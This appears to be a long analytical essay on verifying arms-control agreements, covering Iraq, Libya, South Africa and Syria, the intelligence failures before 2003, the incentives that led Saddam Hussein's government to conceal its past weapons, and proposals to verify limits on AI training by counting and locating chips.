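South Africa's nuclear declaration held up after the 1994 elections, and Libya's held up after 2011, but Libya's chemical declaration did not. In Syria, inspectors had long refused to confirm the declaration, and they turned out to be right. The two nuclear findings had rested on evidence that the governments could not easily alter, such as old logbooks in South Africa and evidence from foreign suppliers in Libya's case. Inspectors had no evidence as good for Libya's mustard agent. These cases are too few to measure how reliable verification is, but the declarations that held up were the ones backed by stronger evidence, as one would expect.

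A new government does not always provide a real test. Russia's military biological laboratories stayed closed to foreigners even after the Soviet Union broke up. Syria's new rulers, by contrast, had fought the old state and had no such programme of their own to protect. New leaders may also not know what their predecessors hid, or may exaggerate it. Russia's delegate hinted at bias when he complained in June 2026 that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly. The best answer is that OPCW teams examined the munitions themselves rather than just taking the new government's word.

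Most states that inspectors have cleared have never had an upheaval of this kind. Their declarations may be as good as South Africa's, but nobody has been able to check them against the archives.

### The inspection that no state has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members test a declaration without waiting for a government to fall. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours.

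The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival, so it can have five days between the first notice and the search. Inspectors watch the exits for part of that period, which makes it hard to drive out a stockpile, but staff could still clean equipment or burn papers. The state may also cover sensitive equipment and limit which rooms the inspectors enter, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is there.

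No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Like an IAEA special inspection, a challenge is a public accusation, and the accuser has to name a place, which may reveal an informant or an intelligence method. The accused state may also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own military sites. The Convention lets states ask each other for explanations first, and governments have preferred to do this quietly.

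The accuser also has a good chance of being embarrassed. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a site holds chemical weapons, and that inspectors arriving after five days' warning would have a 50% chance of finding them if they were there. The inspection would then have only a 40% chance of finding weapons. If it found none, the accuser should still think it 67% likely that the weapons had been there, but the accused state would announce that inspectors had cleared it.

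Each year without a request for a challenge inspection has probably made the first request harder. In Syria, a challenge inspection would have added little except a confrontation, because the decisions of 2013 already let the OPCW inspect undeclared sites that other members named. The right to request one was useless in Libya's case. Before 2011, no foreign government is known to have had evidence of the hidden shells, let alone the name of a depot to inspect.

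## Intelligence and informants: leads and false alarms

Inspectors need a reason to visit one building rather than another. For undeclared sites, that reason has often come from a foreign government, which has its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence (called "national technical means" in treaties) and may also have informants.

Before the 2003 war, Britain gave UN inspectors about 30 pieces of intelligence on 19 sites in Iraq. The inspectors examined nine of the sites, some only partly, and found relevant items at two: 223 illegally imported missile engines and some nuclear documents from 1991. Two out of nine is a good rate for tips about hidden items, but neither find was evidence of the chemical and biological weapons that the British government believed Iraq had.

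### What each kind of source adds

Satellite pictures let analysts watch sites that inspectors don't know about, without asking permission, and compare them over years. The pictures may show a new fence or power line, but they rarely show what happens indoors. Around 2000, American analysts saw construction at a suspected nuclear site in Iraq but learned little about its purpose from the pictures.

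Intercepted messages can reveal orders and intentions, but they are hard to interpret without context. An officer who tells subordinates to clear out anything forbidden may be hiding weapons, or may be making sure that inspectors find no forgotten ones. People who expect eavesdroppers can also mislead them or send messages by courier instead.

Procurement records are useful because the supplier keeps a copy. They exposed Iraq's purchases of growth medium and helped inspectors test Libya's account of its supply network. But a purchase record rarely shows why the goods were bought, which is a serious problem when they are dual-use.

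An informant can explain what a building or a purchase was for, but can also lie, misremember or pass on gossip. In August and September 2002, British officials stated more firmly that Iraq had chemical weapons after receiving a few new reports. Most of the Iraqis behind one of these reports were only assuming that Iraq had such weapons, and another source was repeating "common knowledge".

### Pasechnik, Kamel and Curveball

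When Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989, Western intelligence services already had evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme, so they could compare his account with that evidence. Later visits to Biopreparat institutes confirmed what he had said about the places he knew.

Hussein Kamel, the head of Iraq's military industry, knew far more about his country's weapons than most defectors. On 22 August 1995, two weeks after fleeing to Jordan, he talked for about three hours with Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, and two colleagues. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records him as saying: "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He also said that Iraq had kept blueprints, moulds for making missiles and two hidden missile launchers.

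Parts of Kamel's testimony were unreliable. He first said that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began. When an inspector objected that UNSCOM had found no traces, he said the destruction had happened before the inspectors came. He also denied that Iraq had begun a crash programme in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel, although the Iraqi government had told the IAEA about it.

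Inspectors could not confirm his claim from the documents that Iraq handed over after he defected. They also had little time to question him, because he returned to Iraq in February 1996 and was killed within days.

Governments used what Kamel had said selectively. Democracy Now! recounts that President Bush invoked him in a televised speech on Iraq in October 2002. Newsweek later obtained the record of the 1995 interview and reported his claim that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons. That claim deserved more weight than it got. Kamel had run the programmes, and he had little reason to make Iraq look less dangerous, since he told UNSCOM that he would work against Saddam Hussein's government. But he did have a reason to present himself as the man who had disarmed Iraq, so his word alone could not settle whether the weapons were gone.

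"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Department circulated almost 100 reports from him about biological weapons laboratories on lorries. The German service that questioned him would not let the Americans do so, and the Defense Department did not itself try to find out whether he was reliable.

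There were many warnings:

- In May 2000, an American official who was allowed to meet him briefly noticed that he had a bad hangover, and that he spoke excellent English. The Germans had said he spoke none.
- In 2001, analysts learned that satellite pictures showed a wall across the route his lorries supposedly took. They suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them.
- In April 2002, another foreign service told the CIA that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators.
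- That autumn, a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making it all up.

In December 2002, CIA officers argued heatedly about the informant. The analyst who defended him said his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. But technical accuracy showed only that the mobile laboratories he described could work. The CIA's leaders did not pass the doubts on to Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who presented the laboratories to the Security Council on 5 February 2003.

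After the invasion, investigators in Iraq talked to Curveball's former supervisors and family. He had lost his job in 1995, the year in which he said the secret project began there. He also claimed to have witnessed an accident in 1998 that killed 12 people, but travel records placed him outside Iraq at the time. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall that blocked the route he said the trucks had used. The agency withdrew his reports in May.

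Most of these checks required access to Iraq, but analysts could have decided whether to trust Curveball without them. The people who assessed Pasechnik's and Kamel's accounts could question the men directly and knew what jobs they had held. American analysts had neither advantage with Curveball, yet they relied on him more.

### The American estimate of October 2002

In a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal assessment for senior officials, the US intelligence agencies jointly stated that Iraq had biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In February 2004, Bush set up a commission under Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge, to find out what had gone wrong. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's suspected weapons.

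**Aluminium tubes.** In 2001, American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy a very large number of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA and most other agencies concluded the tubes were for uranium centrifuges. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely for artillery rockets.

The aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy had the same dimensions and alloy as the 81-millimetre rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996. The US Army specialists who called the tubes unsuitable for rockets did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rockets. Centrifuges made from the tubes would have been so inefficient that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, on the grounds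 that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. The Iraq Survey Group agreed after the invasion, although it found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes for the same rockets while still seeking better ones abroad. It attributed this largely to bureaucracy and to engineers' fear of a demanding boss. The Robb-Silberman commission blamed the mistake on poor analysis, because the agencies could have established the important technical facts before the war.

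**Uranium from Niger.** The estimate also said that Iraq was trying to buy uranium in Africa, though this was not among its main judgments. Much of the evidence came from a foreign intelligence service's reports of a deal for 500 tonnes from Niger. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the supposed deal. State Department analysts soon doubted them, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months.

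When the IAEA received copies of documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq in early 2003, it quickly recognised them as forgeries. They contained misspellings, wrong titles and a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then agreed and withdrew its reports of the alleged sale.

*The search for WMD*, part of the British Iraq Inquiry's report, describes the different conclusions that British and American inquiries reached about whether Iraq had sought uranium abroad. In July 2004, the Butler review of British intelligence called the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger in 1999 "well-founded". The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991, and found only one offer of uranium, which Iraq had turned down.

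These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Butler judged whether the intelligence had justified the claim, and an Iraqi ambassador had in fact visited Niger in 1999. The Survey Group investigated what Iraq had done, and it could interview Iraqi officials and read captured files. Its finding is therefore better evidence of what happened, although a failed approach might have left no record.

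The estimate attributed its claim about mobile laboratories to several sources, but nearly all the detail came from Curveball. Three other people had supplied one report each, and one of them later retracted his. American intelligence had already identified another as a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody had withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again.

On 7 March 2003, Hans Blix told the Security Council that UNMOVIC's inspectors had seen mobile food-testing laboratories and workshops but no evidence of forbidden work. After the invasion, coalition troops found two trailers that the CIA described as probable biological weapons plants. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

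British assessments had contained a similar mistake. Officials said that a new report from another source "confirmed" the mobile laboratories. According to the Butler review, the new report only complemented the earlier ones.

### Reading an empty search as proof of hiding

Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, and the commission accepted that it was reasonable to suspect it was still doing so. But the commission criticised analysts for turning this suspicion into a presumption, which they then used to interpret the evidence they should have used to test it. Analysts dismissed Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story, and assumed Iraq had moved a mobile laboratory when satellites showed none where an informant had placed it. A CIA memorandum on the laboratories said that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden".

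A search that finds nothing can never make a laboratory more likely to exist, because the confidence gained by finding one and the confidence lost by finding nothing must balance out on average. Suppose an analyst is 70% sure that a laboratory exists, and a search has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. The search then has a 35% chance of success, which would raise the analyst's confidence to 100%, and a 65% chance of finding nothing, which should lower it to 54%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is still 70%. Skilful concealment would make the fall smaller but could not turn it into a rise.

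British officials reasoned similarly. As UNMOVIC kept finding little, neither ministers nor the intelligence agencies formally reassessed the intelligence. They attributed the lack of evidence to Iraqi deception and weak inspectors. Arms Control Today quotes Blix as saying in June 2003 that he found it puzzling that people could be completely confident that the weapons existed with "zero certainty about where they are".

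The commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the estimates, but one of its own interviews casts some doubt on that conclusion. The Energy Department had rejected the main evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme but still agreed that it had. The department's analyst denied that anyone had pressured the department, but admitted that it had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was *not* rebuilding its programme.

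### How long secret programmes have stayed secret

The opposite failure, missing a real programme, is harder to study. The table gives approximate dates for six programmes or sites that outsiders eventually exposed. "Public confirmation" means an admission, an inspection or a detailed government disclosure.

| Programme or site | Began | First outside suspicion | Public confirmation | Delay from start | Means of discovery |
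|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons (Biopreparat) | 1973 | By 1980 | 1992 | 19 years | Sverdlovsk outbreak, intelligence and Pasechnik, then Yeltsin's admission |
| Iraq's calutrons | About 1982 | 1991 | July 1991 | 9 years | Defectors, then inspectors' photographs |
| Iraq's Al Hakam plant | 1988 | 1991 | 1995 | 7 years | Inspectors' suspicions, then import records |
| Iran's Natanz enrichment plant | About 2000 | By 2002 | February 2003 | 3 years | Intelligence and an exiled opposition group, then an IAEA visit |
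| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | By 2006 | April 2008 | 7 years | Intelligence, including photographs from inside |
| Iran's Fordow enrichment plant | About 2006 | Before 2009 | September 2009 | 3 years | Western intelligence |

The average delay is eight years and the median is seven. Both figures are rough because they depend on what counts as the start. Iran began its centrifuge work in the mid-1980s, so counting from there would raise the delay for Natanz from three years to about 18. In the Soviet case, about 12 of the 19 years came after other governments had begun to suspect a violation, so suspicion alone may not be enough to end the delay.

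A bigger problem is that the table can include only programmes that somebody found. Suppose ten programmes began in 2010, and outsiders find five of them after five years and the other five after 30. A table compiled in 2026 would list only the first five and give an average delay of five years, when the true average is 17.5. A programme that stays secret for good would never appear.

The same problem affects estimates of how often states attempt secret nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count four secret nuclear efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Leaving out the two that began before 1991 gives about 0.06 a year, which they use to support their assumption of 0.05 attempts a year. But this rate includes only the attempts that were discovered, so if outsiders had found only half of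 them, the real rate would be twice as high.

### Do new technologies favour hiders or seekers?

Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world every day, and newer ones carry heat sensors that may reveal a working reactor or enrichment plant. Software can search these pictures for changes and trade records for suspicious patterns. AI can also help a state hide a weapons programme. It could replace some of the specialists the state would otherwise have to recruit, while 3D printing could let the state make centrifuge parts that it once would have had to buy from foreign suppliers, who would have kept records.

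Allison and Herzog built a simple model of the race between hiders and seekers. They give seekers a score of 50 and hiders 20. The hiders' score grows smoothly, because companies keep improving general-purpose technology for their own reasons. The seekers' score rises in steps, because governments tend to invest in detection after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's programme. The further ahead the hiders are, the lower the chance of detection, though it never falls below 10%.

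The table shows the expected number of undetected attempts to build a bomb over ten years.

| How fast hiders' technology doubles at first | With two modest detection upgrades | With three large upgrades, starting in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Every 36 months | 0.17 | Almost 0 |
| Every 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Every 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The model assumes that states make an average of half an attempt per decade and that at least a tenth of attempts are detected, so the expected number of undetected attempts is at most 0.45 per decade. In the fastest case, about four in five attempts stay hidden, and better detectors barely help. If states make more attempts when they expect to escape detection, the expected number of undetected attempts in the fastest case rises to 1.44 per decade, which means a 76% chance of at least one. With the large upgrades, it is 0.90, which means a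 59% chance.

These figures follow from the assumptions, and Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise the question rather than as a forecast. Nobody has measured the starting scores. In the slowest case, AI levels off at about the ability of a good graduate student, which current models have already passed. The fastest case takes its seven-month figure from the pace at which AI models were improving, which is a doubtful measure of how quickly a state could get better at hiding a factory. Even with excellent AI help on design, a state would still need uranium, buildings and electricity.

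AI probably helps hiders most with designing and assembling a bomb, which a state can do in small laboratories that satellites would struggle to identify anyway. Seekers have a better chance of detecting the programme while the state is still making the uranium or plutonium. They would also benefit from starting early, because in the model, upgrading detection two years sooner reduces the risk more than making the upgrade twice as large.

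## Why states with nothing left to hide fail to show it

Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 and badly wanted the UN to lift its trade sanctions, yet it spent years lying about what it used to have. President George W. Bush later said he still wondered why, if Saddam Hussein had no weapons to protect, he would risk a war he was almost certain to lose.

Saddam recorded many meetings with his advisers, and American forces captured the recordings in 2003. Researchers have since used them, with other Iraqi records, to work out what he was thinking.

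### The cheater's dilemma

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes two bad options for Iraq's government. If it revealed more about its past weapons, it would prove that it had lied, and other governments would be less willing to lift sanctions. If it kept denying everything, they would remain suspicious and keep the sanctions anyway.

Iraq first tried to escape the dilemma by getting rid of the evidence. In 1991, Hussein Kamel, the head of Iraq's military industry, advised the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already" (Pauly, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, 2025). Tariq Aziz, a senior minister, feared that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack.

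In May 1995 Saddam's advisers discussed what to say about biological weapons. Aziz wanted to admit having had a programme, because Russia and France could not defend Iraq in the Security Council while its account had such a large gap. Kamel also favoured some disclosure, but advised against admitting that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. Iraq's declaration that July followed Kamel's advice.

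Braut-Hegghammer also finds that Iraq's leaders had trouble controlling their officials. Subordinates were afraid to disclose anything new, even with permission, in case it angered Saddam. Someone who had spent years hiding documents might well have suspected that an order to hand them over was a trap. Inspectors would then have seen an official obstructing them even if Baghdad had ordered cooperation.

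Officials did not always understand the purpose of the orders either. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge research, had to strip his laboratory to its frame, remove the topsoil and build a replica with no detectable uranium. He first thought he was protecting the programme so that Iraq could revive it. By 1993 he had concluded that the deception was mainly a reaction to foreign pressure. More junior officials were even less likely to know what the concealment was for.

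Even Iraq's leaders were unsure what other Iraqis knew. When Kamel defected in August 1995, they had to compile a list of the programmes he could reveal. In 1998 Saddam worried that his senior colleagues might think he still had hidden weapons, and told them, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

Pauly thinks Braut-Hegghammer puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement, because the governments demanding disclosure gave Iraq little reason to expect relief in return. But both explanations can be true. Iraq's leaders held back information because they feared punishment, and disorder helps explain why cooperation could be patchy even when they ordered it.

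### When disclosure pays

Suppose a state has destroyed its weapons but has never admitted having them. Getting sanctions lifted would be worth 10 to it. If it confesses and sanctions stay, it ends up 6 worse off than before, because its enemies can now prove that it lied. If it says nothing, its position does not change, which counts as 0. If q is the chance that the other side will lift sanctions once satisfied, confessing is worth:

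10q − 6(1 − q)

This is positive only if q is more than 37.5%. But if the other side already knows most of the secret, a confession reveals little. If the state then loses 1 instead of 6 when a confession fails to end sanctions, confessing is worthwhile whenever q is above about 9%.

| Chance that sanctions end after a confession | Value of confessing a well-kept secret | Value of confessing what the other side mostly knows |
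|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| 20% | −2.8 | 1.2 |
| 5% | −5.2 | −0.5 |

Iraq behaved much as the example predicts. In 1991 it admitted planning a centrifuge plant at Al-Furat after inspectors presented evidence. It disclosed far more in 1995, when it assumed Kamel was telling inspectors everything.

A threat gives the state a new reason to confess only if the state believes that confessing will prevent the attack. If it expects to lose 20 in an attack whether or not it confesses, both options become worse by 20 and the choice between them stays the same.

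### Sanctions that would outlast the weapons

The 1991 ceasefire resolution provided for lifting sanctions once inspectors had verified that Iraq was disarmed. Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993, hoping that this would end the sanctions immediately, but they remained in place. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to try to force an end to the sanctions, then backed down.

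After Kamel defected, Iraqi officials put boxes of weapons documents in a henhouse on his chicken farm and hinted to inspectors that they should look there. The move looked like another trick and was partly an attempt to blame Kamel, but the CIA later judged it a real effort to come clean while saving face, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports*. Iraq expected the disclosure to improve its standing with the UN, but the documents confirmed that it had been deceiving the inspectors, and more intrusive inspections followed.

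The inspectors were right to look harder after learning how much they had missed, but to the Iraqi government it seemed that disclosure only led to more demands.

American officials then said openly that disarmament would not be enough. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and called for a new government there. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to overthrow Saddam. Rolf Ekeus, the former head of UNSCOM, later said that his strategy depended on a credible promise to lift sanctions, which American leaders could not make for political reasons.

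Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998. In the example's terms, q had probably fallen so low that Iraq had too little reason to confess, even if confessing would have done it almost no harm.

The American statements cannot explain why Iraq began lying in 1991, when its leaders still expected a short inspection and quick sanctions relief. The prospect of relief also does not explain why Saddam let inspectors back in 2002, when he had even less reason to trust Washington. Pauly concedes that his theory does not account for the 2002 decision.

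### Was Saddam trying to deter Iran?

A rival explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. It rests mainly on his conversations with an FBI agent, George Piro, after his capture. The FBI reports that Saddam misled the world about his weapons because he feared another Iranian invasion. In Piro's summary of one conversation, quoted by The Spokesman-Review, Saddam was more worried about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the US response if he kept inspectors out.

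That summary does not show that Saddam was bluffing, because a leader can keep inspectors out to hide his army's weakness without wanting anyone to think he has anthrax. Battle (2009), in *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI*, notes that Saddam also called it a mistake to have destroyed weapons without UN supervision. He would be unlikely to regret that if he had wanted others to remain unsure whether he still had them.

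Pauly finds no new support for the bluffing theory in the Iraqi records, which show officials trying to hide past programmes from the UN and get sanctions lifted. The private recordings are better evidence than the interviews, because Saddam made them at the time, but spoke to Piro as a prisoner who had to explain a disastrous policy. Iraq also kept telling the world it had no weapons. Fear of Iran probably made Saddam less willing to accept inspections, but it seems unlikely to be the main reason he concealed so much.

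### Promises to South Africa and Libya

South Africa had also doubted that giving up its weapons would bring relief from sanctions. Pauly's *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* argues that it refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because other governments had tied their nuclear demands to ending apartheid. Joining the treaty alone would not have ended the sanctions. President F. W. de Klerk gave up both apartheid and the bombs, so he had much better reason to expect relief than Saddam did. However, the end of apartheid was the main cause of South Africa's disarmament.

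Libya needed more persuasion. Pauly's *They Will Laugh at Us* describes Muammar Gaddafi's fear that the United States would use a confession as grounds to attack. In October 2003, American and British intelligence seized centrifuge parts bound for Libya and told the Libyans privately instead of announcing it. In November they gave Libya's intelligence chief a recording of the head of the country's nuclear programme discussing enrichment with the supplier, A. Q. Khan. Libya revealed more after each step.

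American troops captured Saddam on 13 December, and Gaddafi then hesitated over a nearly finished deal. The capture made the threat to him more frightening, but it also made him doubt that disarming would save him. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, telephoned Gaddafi on 17 December to promise a positive response, and Libya made its announcement two days later.

The evidence that these assurances persuaded Gaddafi comes mostly from his son and from American and British officials, who had reason to be proud of the deal. But the United States did reward Libya. By the end of June 2006 it had lifted most sanctions, restored diplomatic relations and taken Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. That month Britain and Libya signed a joint letter promising not to use force against each other.

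In 2011 Britain and the United States joined an air campaign in Libya's civil war, and rebels overthrew and killed Gaddafi. Western leaders said they were protecting civilians, and accounts of the White House debate suggest the 2003 bargain hardly came up. A few junior officials did warn that Iran might conclude it needed nuclear weapons to prevent an American attack.

Other governments quickly cited Libya as a warning against giving up weapons programmes. In March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming and then attacked it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also held up Gaddafi's surrender of his nuclear equipment as a mistake. Iran still accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a 2015 deal, so Libya's example did not rule out such agreements. But the United States withdrew from that deal three years later, giving governments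 another reason to doubt its promises.

### What else inspectors might see

Even a state that expects relief may refuse inspections because they would reveal other secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model a deal between a state that could arm secretly and another that monitors it. More openness makes cheating easier to detect but may also show the monitoring state how to attack.

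Inspections must therefore be revealing enough to deter cheating. If we ignore the model's discounting of future gains, this requires:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret work produces a weapon, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects the work. S is the reward for complying, which the state loses if its work is detected or produces a weapon. G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of the work. If λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, monitoring must have at least a 44% chance of detecting the work to deter the state.

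Inspections must also reveal little enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack. Deterring cheating requires at least a 44% chance of detecting secret work, so no deal is possible if inspections with more than a 30% chance would reveal too much. If a less revealing method raised that safe limit to 70%, any chance of detection between 44% and 70% would work.

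A state may have reason to refuse inspectors even if it has very few weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because its stocks were so low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

Coe and Vaynman argue that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. I think this goes too far. Their model has no false alarms, so a state that complies always looks compliant. But Iraq could not account for weapons it had destroyed without records, however much access it gave inspectors. Bush may also have already decided to remove Saddam Hussein, since he reportedly told senators in March 2002 that "we're taking him out".

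### Spies among the inspectors

The trade-off was severe in Iraq, because the Special Security Organisation both hid evidence of the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but inspecting them would also have revealed how he was guarded, at a time when the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him.

Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with its security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

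UNSCOM was vulnerable to this because governments supplied and paid nearly all its staff. UNMOVIC acknowledged a strong perception that the United States, and perhaps to a lesser degree Britain, had compromised UNSCOM's independence. Iraq banned American inspectors for a time. In December 1998, American and British aircraft began bombing Iraq within about a day of the inspectors leaving. This must have strengthened Iraq's suspicion that inspections helped the two countries choose targets.

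Spying also gave Iraq a convenient excuse for obstructing inspectors. It had obstructed them in 1991, when it really was hiding nuclear documents, and inspectors who were refused entry to a site could not tell whether it held weapons papers or bodyguards' rotas.

### Ways to protect secrets

Managed access lets inspectors check a sensitive place under agreed restrictions, such as covering equipment unrelated to the inspection. In February 1998 Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, agreed with Tariq Aziz that diplomats would accompany inspectors into Saddam's palaces. The visits went ahead, but Iraq stopped cooperating that August. The agreement had offered little hope that sanctions would be lifted. In the passage that the Heritage Foundation's *The Anatomy of Clinton's Failure in Iraq* quotes, Annan promised only to raise the matter.

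Limits on what inspectors could see worked better in the talks that led to the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that this would give Soviet inspectors the same access to secret American technology. It later proposed intrusive inspections at a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments accepted that some cheating might escape detection. Coe and Vaynman treat this as good evidence that better procedures can make a deal possible, though Soviet leaders had also decided that their military was using secrecy mostly to hide its own incompetence.

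There is less evidence that the UN can solve the problem by hiring inspectors directly. UNMOVIC employed its own staff and got prompt access almost everywhere in 2002 and 2003, but Iraq was then facing an invasion, which may explain the access. A government could also still recruit a UN-employed inspector as a spy.

Telling a state what outsiders already know has a better record of encouraging disclosure, as Libya's admissions in 2003 show. But it can endanger intelligence sources, and the CIA accepted that seizing the centrifuge shipment might expose its informants in Khan's network. Revealing what outsiders know also helps a dishonest state work out which secrets are still safe. When American and British experts first visited Libya after the seizure, the Libyans told them more about missiles and chemical weapons but still insisted that the nuclear programme was only for electricity.

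## Secret AI training: counting chips and finding hidden data centres

An AI model learns during training, when computers perform an enormous number of arithmetic operations on text, pictures and other data. An international treaty limiting training would need a way to show that no government or company was secretly breaking it. No such treaty exists, but researchers have drafted several, and in most of them, inspectors would start by counting chips.

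*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of operations in a training run and enforce the cap by tracking AI chips and checking what their owners do with them. *Plan A*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026, also depends on a deal between those two countries. The nonprofit wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and making AI companies more open, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

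### Why chips and not buildings

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on material because 25 kilograms of uranium-235, unlike a bomb design, cannot be copied. The code for training an AI model is as easy to copy as a bomb design, but the computing power, or compute, comes mostly from specialised chips that only a few factories can make. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* names Nvidia and Huawei as designers of such chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China as manufacturers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

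Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, though they would watch data centres too. A hidden data centre may be hard to detect, and a state could divide a training run among many smaller sites. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would restrict, and their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

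The comparison with uranium is imperfect. Chips shed no particles for inspectors to collect on a cotton cloth, and the same chip can run a hospital's software or train a forbidden model. The number of chips needed to train a given model also falls as programmers find better methods, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same.

Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors who find them can count them. South Africa's uranium balance had a huge margin of error because nobody had measured the waste properly. Iraq's imported Scud missiles are a closer precedent, since UN inspectors used numbered parts and a supplier's delivery records to account for nearly all of them.

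### From the factory to the data centre

A chip balance would work like the balances in Iraq:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips counted in inspected data centres − chips that inspectors saw destroyed

Suppose factories have made 10 million AI chips. Inspectors count 9.5 million in data centres and confirm that owners scrapped 400,000, so 100,000 are missing. Those chips could be training a secret model, or they could be sitting in a warehouse because a customer went bankrupt.

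For new chips, the count would begin inside the factory. Inspectors could install cameras, count parts at different stages of production and check that defective ones were scrapped. They could also compare the factory's figures with those of its suppliers, much as UNSCOM did for Iraq's growth medium. If each chip needs six stacks of memory and the memory companies delivered 66 million stacks, the factory had enough for 11 million chips. If it reported only 10 million, it would have to explain the difference.

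Inspectors would need sales records for chips already sold. A chip may pass from its manufacturer to a server builder, then to a distributor and a cloud company, and each may know only the next buyer. Most chips should still be easy to find. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about *Plan A*, report that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. Inspectors would have to trace the other 1% through the records.

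Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to make sure nobody moves them. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple method that states could use immediately, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and leave cameras behind. As with Iran's uranium, the count is reliable only while the cameras keep working.

The chips could also report their location. Servers in known places would send a chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds of the server sending its message must have come from less than 600 kilometres away. This would reveal the chip's general location without foreigners having to enter the building. However, somebody who extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart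 think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

### What today's records miss

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Smuggling despite these rules gives some idea of how well governments and companies can now trace chips.

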